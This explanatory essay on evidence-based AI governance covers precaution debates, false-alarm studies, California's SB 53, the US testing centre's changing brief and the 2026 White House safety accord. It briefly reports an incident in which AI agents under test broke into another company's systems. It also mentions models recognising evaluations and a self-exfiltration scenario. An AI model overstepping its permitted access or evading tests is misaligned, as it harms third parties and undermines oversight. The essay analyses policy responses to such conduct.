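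Casper and colleagues don't go as far as Thompson. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. This puts them fairly close to Bommasani and his co-authors, despite the sharp tone of the dispute.

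### Measures that help whichever risks prove real

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Screening DNA orders, for example, helps whether or not AI supplied the attacker's plan. Governments could also pay people to find security flaws in the computer systems that hospitals and schools use. Even if AI turned out not to make cyberattacks worse, the hospitals would still be safer from ordinary criminals.

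Some of their other proposals would help only if their view of AI is right. They support releasing open models, which anyone can download, and dividing regulation among several bodies. They admit that these measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and preparing to change course, but a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

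Resilience also does little against a harm nobody could recover from. It restricts AI companies less, but it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which makes a single order to a few companies tempting. But they argue that such an order would gain only a few months, because open models soon catch up with the best closed ones.

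The Hugging Face break-in counts against part of their original argument, the claim that systems which misinterpret commands would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted them with consequential decisions. OpenAI's agents harmed another company while they were only being tested. Early failures can therefore do damage outside the test, even if they also prompt a redesign.

Narayanan and Kapoor say what would undermine their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and listed the prospects for such self-improvement among the subjects that need evidence. They still think resilience "must become central".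 Someone who expects rapid self-improvement can accept most of their resilience measures while rejecting their case against restrictions.

### How far the tobacco analogy goes

Industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Tobacco companies stressed inconclusive studies long after the main danger was clear, and fossil fuel companies cast doubt on climate change although their own researchers had warned of severe harm. Casper and colleagues describe this as a "deny and delay" playbook, which industries also used against action on acid rain and the ozone layer. To show how familiar the language is, they print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the subject. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and another is from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in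 2024.

Calls for more evidence can be honest even when they closely resemble the tobacco industry's. After a 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, some campaigners wanted the vaccine withdrawn. Health agencies kept recommending it, and large studies later found no link, so those who had insisted on better evidence were right. We remember tobacco partly because the danger turned out to be real, so lists of famous delays tend to leave out the cases in which waiting was wise.

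The evidence was also much stronger for tobacco than it is for AI-caused extinction. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, after more than a decade of studies comparing smokers with non-smokers. Researchers have no comparable record for AI-caused extinction. The tobacco analogy works better for AI harms that already have victims, such as fraud.

Readers should still know about financial interests. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them, though members of the group disclosed a number of company ties when they wrote about the subject again in 2025. Such ties don't make the article's argument wrong. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*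 similarly distinguishes resistance by vested interests from resistance by scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

People who say evidence is missing are better judged by what they do about it. Tobacco companies hid some of the evidence they had. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to disclose more, agencies to collect reports of harm, and the law to protect outside researchers. Any of these measures could produce evidence against their own view. A developer that called the evidence too weak while keeping its incident records secret would look much more like the tobacco companies.

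### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution say that it leads governments to regulate many risks that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, tested this claim. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, collecting 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist. Their list of cases gives these totals:

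| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false and regulators acted | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

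The other three genuine false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can cause harm. After an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, President Ford requested $135 million to vaccinate all Americans. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Doctors found that a rare nerve disease affected one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government later paid $83 million in compensation. Ford's decision was still defensible, because every previous new strain of flu had led to a major epidemic.

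The study shows that the critics' examples were weak, but not how often precautionary regulation is mistaken. Most of the cases came from four works, and none came from a random sample of regulations. Critics presumably chose cases that looked like mistakes, so it is notable that only four cases met the definition. But the sample leaves out any needless rules they overlooked.

The result also depends heavily on the undecided cases. If regulators had acted in all 32 and the risks all proved unreal, false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the total. It is hard to prove that something is harmless, so a needless regulation could remain in the undecided group for decades.

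*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised the original version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that a risk could meet the study's criteria for "real" even if no one had shown any real or potential harm. For example, he said, regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions were treated as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

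The study concludes that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Its evidence doesn't support this comparison, because the agency's first volume deliberately collected missed warnings, so the number it lists can't show that they are more common than false alarms.

Their point about alternatives is more useful for AI policy. Limits on food irradiation did little harm to consumers because companies could also make food safer through better hygiene. Before restricting an AI system, officials can ask what its users would do instead. If a hospital could use another tool that works nearly as well, a mistaken restriction would do much less harm.

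### A worked example: act now or wait for a study?

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. It can be worth waiting for such research, but only if the delay doesn't do too much harm.

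Suppose, using invented numbers, that a risk would cause $100 million in harm if it is real, and that a precaution costs $4 million and would avert half the harm. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability that the risk is real, multiplied by $50 million, is greater than $4 million, so the probability must be above 8%. Officials think it is 5%, so acting now would lose $1.5 million on average (0.05 × $50 million − $4 million = −$1.5 million).

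A study could help officials decide whether to act. Suppose it gives a positive result 80% of the time when the risk is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the risk would be real in 50, and the study would detect 40 of them. It would also give false alarms in 190 of the other 950. The probability that the risk is real is therefore 40 ÷ 230, or about 17%, after a positive result and 10 ÷ 770, or about 1%, after a negative one. Officials should act if the result is positive but not if it is negative.

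Across the 1,000 situations, acting on positive results would avert 40 × 50 = 2,000 units of harm and cost 230 × 4 = 920 units. The net benefit is 1,080 units, so the study is worth about 1.1 units per situation, before subtracting the cost of running it.

If waiting for the study halves the harm that officials can still avert, the precaution averts only 25 units, and the study's value falls to (40 × 25 − 920) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1. The delay raises the probability needed for action from 8% to 16%, which the 17% probability after a positive result barely exceeds.

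The best choice also depends on the starting probability:

| Choice | Average gain starting at 5% | Average gain starting at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Study first, with no loss from waiting | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Study first, when waiting halves the avertable harm | 0.1 | 1.8 |

An official who initially sees a 15% chance that a risk is real should wait for more evidence if the precaution would prevent just as much harm later, but should act immediately if waiting would halve the harm it can prevent.

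Officials may be able to act partly now. Suppose they could spend 1 of the 4 units on preparations that prevent any loss from waiting, then spend the other 3 only after a positive result. Starting at 5%, this would be worth about 0.3, compared with 0.1 for simply waiting. The preparations could include training inspectors or writing emergency rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows the inputs, including whether a given AI policy would reduce the harm or increase it. That is a good reason not to trust the exact result or to automate the decision, but the calculation can still show which disagreements matter. In the earlier adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, on opposite sides of the 8% threshold. If the precaution cost 0.05 instead of 4, the threshold would be 0.1%, and both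 groups should support the precaution. Few precautions are likely to cost that little and still halve the expected harm from a catastrophe, but officials can look for the ones that come closest.

### Rules that produce evidence

Some rules are worth having mainly because they improve later decisions. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting on risk assessments and protecting employees who reveal violations. In their February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, the European Union had adopted 14 at least partly, while Britain had adopted one, a government AI institute.

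Disclosure rules can change how companies behave as well as what outsiders know. Lawyers often advise employees not to write down a product's dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. A company may therefore learn less about its own product than it should. Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to document their risks and letting courts compare a developer's practices with those of its competitors. A developer that skipped a standard test would then have more to fear from a lawsuit.

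They describe the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registration as practically negligible. That seems right for registering a model that cost hundreds of millions to train, but a thorough risk assessment takes scarce experts away from other work. Companies could also produce long documents that reveal little, so the rules should require specific facts, such as which version a company tested, for how long, and what it changed as a result.

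Incident reports reveal harms that occur outside tests. Databases built from news stories miss unpublicized incidents, so regulators need reports from developers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to examine EU and US rules. The EU AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents and lets regulators share the information with their American counterparts. But the duty to report has important limits, and LawAI urges regulators to interpret it in light of its purpose so that events like the break-in don't go unreported. LawAI also cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which came to light only later.

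Outside testing can check what a developer reports about itself. Researchers who test a model's safeguards often have to break its terms of use, for instance by tricking it into answering a dangerous question, and the company could ban or sue them. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbour", which would protect people who follow agreed rules and report problems responsibly. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides of the debate support safe harbours, transparency and auditing, but as of May 2026 they had not seen concrete federal action on any of them.

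### Agreeing on the response in advance

Governments and companies can also commit to act if a particular finding appears. Anthropic responded to test results in a similar way when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. A government might commit to making a developer restrict access to a model within 30 days if two independent trials find that novices can complete a certain laboratory task with its help. Someone who doubts that trials will ever find this can support the commitment because they expect it to impose little burden.

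That works only if the test rarely gives false alarms. In the worked example, a sceptic who starts at 0.12% would expect the study to come out positive about 20% of the time, nearly always by mistake. A positive result would raise their probability to only about 0.5%. At the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1% for a positive result to bring the sceptic to 8%. Both groups should therefore examine the test before they agree to the trigger, and requiring a second trial may help if it doesn't share the first one's flaws.

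The response also has to be fast enough. Before the 1976 vaccinations, one adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Records of the meeting suggest the committee never properly discussed the idea. Some members reportedly rejected it during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people started falling ill. That was a serious objection for a fast-spreading flu, though storing the vaccine would have avoided its side effects when no epidemic came. An AI trigger that takes effect only after people have downloaded an open model would also be too slow.

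Regular reviews can correct badly chosen triggers. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators of new technologies make such reviews their default. For extreme outcomes, it recommends specifying the danger and planning for scenarios in advance, because a review after an irreversible disaster comes too late.

### How California moved from a veto to a law

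In California, a dispute over evidence led to legislation. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He said AI policy must be based on "empirical evidence and science", and asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to prepare a report. They published a draft for comment in March 2025 and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers.

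The report took no position on any bill, but it rejected the idea that lawmakers must wait for observed harm. It also counted modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence. It warned that early choices can be hard to reverse and recommended that the state "trust but verify" what companies say.

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. At first it mainly protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster. In July 2025, after the report appeared, he added disclosure and incident-reporting duties. The legislature passed the bill that September and Newsom signed it. Its opening findings cite the expert group and closely follow several of its principles:

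| What the report recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Publish information about safety practices | Large developers must publish their safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees who report certain dangers gain legal protection |
| Collect reports of harmful events | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days |
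| Support evaluation by outsiders | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but needn't hire any |
| Set thresholds that can change | The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a state department must review the definitions each year |

The timing and wording are good evidence that the report influenced the law. It probably also helped that leading companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, which made the new bill easier to accept. Because the law omits compulsory outside evaluation, the state has few means to verify what companies disclose and mostly has to trust them.

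Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* (2026) doubts that this gradual approach is fast enough. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours transparency first and binding rules later, but expects "powerful AI" within one or two years. SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, passed nearly three years after ChatGPT launched, so the article questions whether legislators would pass stricter rules in less than a year. Passing the stricter rules now, to take effect only after a specified finding, would avoid some of that delay.

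SB 53's reporting rules may also not capture some of the evidence such a trigger would need. LawAI warns that state laws may be poorly suited to events like the Hugging Face break-in. Most of SB 53's categories of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already materialised, so a developer might not have to report a break-in that physically hurt nobody.

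## Building the findings into government, and what gets in the way

Assessments of AI risk usually have to change everyday practice, such as which tests a company runs, what a ministry demands from its suppliers, or whether anyone in government sees a model before its public release. Few lead to a law like SB 53. A careful study of American cities found that stronger evidence barely made such changes in practice more likely.

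### What cities did with their own evidence

Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, to run 73 randomised trials of letters, emails and similar messages. In one, some people with unpaid traffic fines received the city's usual letter and others a simpler one, and the researchers counted how many in each group paid within three months. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos later asked every department involved whether it had kept using what it had tested.

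The new messages worked fairly well, raising the average response by 1.9 percentage points from a baseline of 15%. But the cities adopted them in only 20 of the 73 cases (27%). The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Departments adopted 30% of the messages that clearly worked and 25% of those that had no effect or backfired. The researchers and practitioners whom DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed had expected 47% and 11%.

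Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent a message of that kind. Cities adopted the new version of an existing message in 14 of 21 cases (67%), but kept a message the trial had introduced in only 6 of 52 (12%). Cities that dropped a new message sent nothing in its place. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference in adoption to inertia. Improving an existing letter means editing a template, while continuing a new one requires finding staff and a place for it in the calendar.

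The researchers tested some rival explanations. Printing costs can't account for the gap, because it was similar for online messages. Differences between well-run and badly run cities can't explain it either, because the gap also appeared within individual cities. But nobody randomly assigned cities to use old or new messages, so some hidden difference may still contribute.

Because of this inertia, the cities gained only a third of what they would have gained by adopting every message that worked. When asked what would have helped, city employees ranked a decision by their leaders to make adoption a priority near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

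These percentages won't carry over to AI. A clearer letter costs almost nothing and few people oppose it, and city staff had helped design the trials. A rule that delays a profitable AI model has powerful opponents and often rests on research that no official took part in, so adoption should be rarer. On the other hand, a warning about a pandemic will catch a leader's attention more easily than a finding about unpaid fines. Adoption rates also vary a lot between settings. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study in which 54% of 633 Chinese policy experiments later went national, and another in which 24% of 41 innovations funded by the American aid agency reached over a million people.

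The finding about routines probably transfers best, partly because the aid study also found that innovations spread further when they used established channels. For example, a bank regulator that already inspects payment systems can add a question about cloned voices, while a new office for AI fraud would need staff, money and someone to defend its budget next year.

### Changing practice without a new law

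There are several ways to attach a finding to something that officials or companies already do. Take the trials that measured how much AI helps novices with biology:

| Route | What officials could do with the finding | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Write a novice trial into the standard that auditors use | Companies can ignore a voluntary standard |
| Procurement terms | Buy only from suppliers that run the trial and share the results | It binds only companies that want the contract |
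| Testing agreement | Obtain a model before release and run the trial themselves | The company can end the agreement |
| Seconded scientist | Borrow a virologist for a year to interpret results for ministers | The knowledge leaves with the scientist |
| Scheduled review | Reopen the safeguards each year with newer trials | Reviewers can wave the old rules through |

The main advantage of these routes is speed. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The ECB already supervised those banks, so it didn't have to wait for a parliament to pass a law.

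The American government's testing agreements also came quickly, and no legislature had to approve them. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in November 2023, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI the following August. By May 2026, its successor, CAISI, had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements give CAISI deep access. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, says developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

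Routes that don't need legislation also cause less conflict, because opponents have no bill to defeat, and they make mistakes easier to fix. For example, an agency can rewrite a test as soon as it learns that models are recognising it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* gives another reason to keep rules easy to correct: the people a rule constrains may find ways round it.

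Classified testing weakens accountability. In June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Companies that join the voluntary scheme give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before releasing them to "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Campaigners asked the president to release it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

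Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed hacking test could help hackers. But it also keeps outside scientists from telling whether the threshold is too high or too low, and makes it hard for the companies to challenge it. The same lack of publicity let New York's fraud system grow harsher with little opposition. Quiet changes are also easy to reverse, for the same reason they are easy to correct.

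### Losing the people who understand the evidence

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies to legislators, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In its 23 years, the office produced some 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Its analysts usually set out several policy options without choosing between them, which made them close to Pielke's idea of an honest broker.

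Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment the next year. Critics said its reports took too long and duplicated work by other bodies, and some thought it leaned left. Closing it saved a little over $20 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still legally exists but has no staff or budget.

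Congress can still commission technology assessments from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which set up a larger science team in 2019. But by then the analysts from the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995, had long since dispersed. A legislature that closes such an office loses people who know which earlier studies failed and whom to call about a new one, and it can't get them back by restoring the budget.

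Governments can recruit quickly, but keeping staff is a separate problem. By July 2024 the Biden administration had hired more than 200 people through its "AI Talent Surge", according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. In the city trials, departments that still employed the person who had worked on the trial adopted its results 33% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. With so few trials, chance could explain the difference, but it would be sensible to have two people learn each test and to overlap one secondment with the next.

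### When a new government changes the brief

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, after about a year and a half under its original name. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

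Observers disagreed at the time about how much had changed. MacKenzie saw the same core mission under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition (*Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*).

For the first year, the testing record supported MacKenzie. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived the change of government, although MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. Researchers working on bias, privacy and misinformation probably lost the most. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes the focus narrowing towards cybersecurity and alignment, the problem of making AI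 systems pursue the goals people intend.

Officials could still take "demonstrable" to mean that they should fund research only on risks that someone has already demonstrated. Nobody in government would then be looking when a speculative risk starts to become real. An agency could avoid this by reserving a small, fixed share of its tests for risks that are supported mainly by argument.

By autumn 2026 the centre was in worse shape. Its new director lasted only days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST took over as acting director. The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress were asking why. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November, says officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office.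 By then the government had renamed the centre again, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence", the president's preferred term.

A White House official justified closer supervision of the US AI testing agency by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people hope the agency will get more money and attention if it is closer to the president. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the technology industry. Outsiders can't check for this unless the evaluations are published.

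The centre's history shows that renaming a body matters less than changing who it reports to and whether it publishes its findings. A fixed term for the director, or a legal duty to publish a summary of each evaluation by a set deadline, would have protected the centre better than its old name did. Either would probably have required Congress to pass a law.

### Testing with the companies' permission

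Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the funding of its American counterpart, which AP puts at $10 million a year. But when Britain set up the institute in 2023, it had no legal power to demand access to a model and relied instead on promises that leading companies had made at the Bletchley Park summit.

Those promises took time to produce results. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before release. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

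A tester without legal powers has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. It can't easily insist on another month of testing, or publish a damning result against the developer's wishes, if it also wants access to the next model. METR's investigators admitted to a similar worry when they drafted their report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to AP, companies can also limit the access of the private firms that evaluate them, or stop using those firms.

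Legal powers would have drawbacks too. A company forced to cooperate might have its lawyers read every email and send only what the law required, whereas engineers who cooperate willingly may point out problems the tester would have missed. A government could keep the voluntary arrangement for everyday work and use a legal power to compel access only when a company refuses or after a serious incident.

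### Regulators who depend on the regulated

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery when a regulator depends on a company's knowledge. America's aviation regulator has long let manufacturers' employees help certify aircraft because they know the designs best. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. Congress tightened the rules in 2020.

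AI regulators have an even larger knowledge gap to close, and the American testing centre has two conflicting jobs. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, so the same small staff help the companies and judge their products. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, and a better-funded tester would be harder to fool, but companies also have reason to prefer a friendly federal tester to 50 state regulators.

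The public-comment study found little sign that companies overwhelm American regulators with research, but comments are only one channel of influence. For the classified hacking tests, the Federation of American Scientists proposes adding an assessor between the developers and the agencies that decide. It suggests research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which are federally funded and can take on little outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. Adding an assessor would take extra time, but the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They would offer less protection against political pressure, because the same government funds them.

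### Slow procedure

Putting findings into technical standards can be slow. Under the EU's AI Act, companies can follow European technical standards to show that a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applicants, complies with the law. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies still had no standards to follow.

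Standards committees work slowly for some good reasons. They seek consensus among companies, national bodies and others, and a standard that few people have checked may be wrong or favour one firm's product. But large companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, while most charities and universities can't, so the slow pace also tends to increase industry's influence.

An agency can reduce the delay by keeping a standard's lasting requirements separate from the details that will soon be out of date. The standard could require developers to test whether their model helps novices and to report the uncertainty, while a short annex lists the tasks and the baseline. A small technical group could then update the annex every six months without reopening the rest of the standard.

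### Sudden public attention

A shocking event can overcome most of these obstacles for a while. The White House accord on AI safety came just eleven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. AP also links a series of policy changes by Trump to the resignation of a little-known Anthropic engineer who warned about the dangers of AI. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that many researchers expect governments to adopt costly measures only after such "warning shots".

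Mengesha explains that so little is done to prepare for AI accidents because everyone benefits slightly from preparation, but a few companies and agencies bear most of the cost. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments based on climate change, players contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is needed, cooperation collapses, even though they would all prefer to cooperate.

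When a risk gets public attention, politicians under pressure prefer measures they can announce within days, which may not deal with the cause. Views on the risk can also become a matter of party loyalty. Americans' views on COVID-19 precautions split along party lines within months, and after that a new study of masks persuaded few people on either side. AI may still divide voters by party, though it mostly hasn't so far. Voters in both conservative and liberal areas have opposed data centres, for example.

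Mengesha proposes a public registry of "if-then" plans. A public authority would describe scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself outside its developer's control, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file what they would do, when, and with what resources. Someone could then notice before a crisis that two plans conflict or that nobody has agreed to act first. Good plans could help a company qualify for government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own plan required it to could forfeit a bond. Nobody has tried this for AI, and companies may resist it because fixed plans leave them less room to bargain. Even a modest version would give officials plans to work from after the next incident.

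### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, the most important current attempt to change AI companies' practice without a law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers each company should have: technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees them all. The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.

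Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised its "self-policing". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but sees unanswered questions. A former official of CFIUS, the committee that vets foreign investment in the United States, is harsher in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. The official says any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise.

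On 3 December the White House and the companies added some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. By law, the agreements that CFIUS makes with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and these tests show what the December meeting changed:

| Test | September text | December additions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Names the dangers, but no common testing method | Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
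| Verifiable | Calls for an outside auditor, with no duty to publish the results | Companies to form an internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Monitorable | Companies report to their own boards | Companies "will aim" for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |
| Enforceable | No penalties | Still voluntary |

The dates are an improvement, because journalists can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor and who it is. They still won't know what the auditor was allowed to see. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that there is no common auditor or method. One company might therefore commission a thorough investigation and another a review of its paperwork, and both could say they had complied.

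The Biden administration's 2023 voluntary commitments give some idea of how well AI companies keep such promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

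These scores understate what the companies did. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it prevents theft. Some of the 16 companies also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect. But the scores could also overstate the commitments' effect, because companies got credit for things they would have done anyway. The researchers recommend precise promises suited to each company, with public evidence of what each one did, such as a report after six months. The new accord has a better-chosen list of companies and, since December, some precise dates, but it still lacks the public evidence.

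The city trials suggest which parts will last. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that many AI developers already have internal safety teams, so for them the second layer mostly means expanding an existing routine. Board committees on AI safety and outside auditors with broad access are newer to most of these companies, and will need budgets and people who insist on them. If public attention fades, the internal teams will therefore probably outlast the auditors, which is unfortunate because the auditors provide the outside check.

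#### Is it layering?

So far, the accord looks like layering, the addition of new rules to old ones. It repeals nothing, and the companies still have to obey state laws such as SB 53. But the signatories can abandon the accord whenever they like, and weak rules can also prevent stronger ones, since companies could tell Congress that the accord makes a law unnecessary. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law.

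Layers tend to last when people come to depend on them, as savers did on the private pensions that conservatives added alongside the public ones. Auditors, insurers and customers could come to depend on the accord in the same way. If hospitals and banks refused to buy a model without an audit, a company that dropped its auditor would lose sales no matter who was president. Government departments could start by asking for the audit in their own contracts.

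State and federal law could also make the accord last. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois now requires safety audits, that California has passed laws to validate AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles. The companies may want some legislation. They promised to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development. A law that defined what rivals may discuss would reduce the legal risk of those meetings.

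AP reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. The testing centre would be the obvious body to read and compare the audits, but it has no permanent director and only $10 million a year, so it would struggle to do this for six of the richest companies in the world.

### Can more oversight mean less control?

If the accord does last, its extra layers might not work as intended. Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that adding oversight can leave an organisation with less control over its AI. At a bank that uses AI to approve loans, for example, technical staff might run the system, compliance staff interpret the rules, lawyers manage liability, and another team look after the data. If the system starts rejecting sound applicants, all of them may be entitled to report the problem, but none may have clear authority to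 switch it off.

Frimpong expects fear of liability to make each of them hesitate. Some of the new bodies may exist largely for show, such as an ethics committee that can't veto anything. A bank that buys its AI, and perhaps its compliance software, from outside suppliers is still responsible for a system it can't inspect or change.

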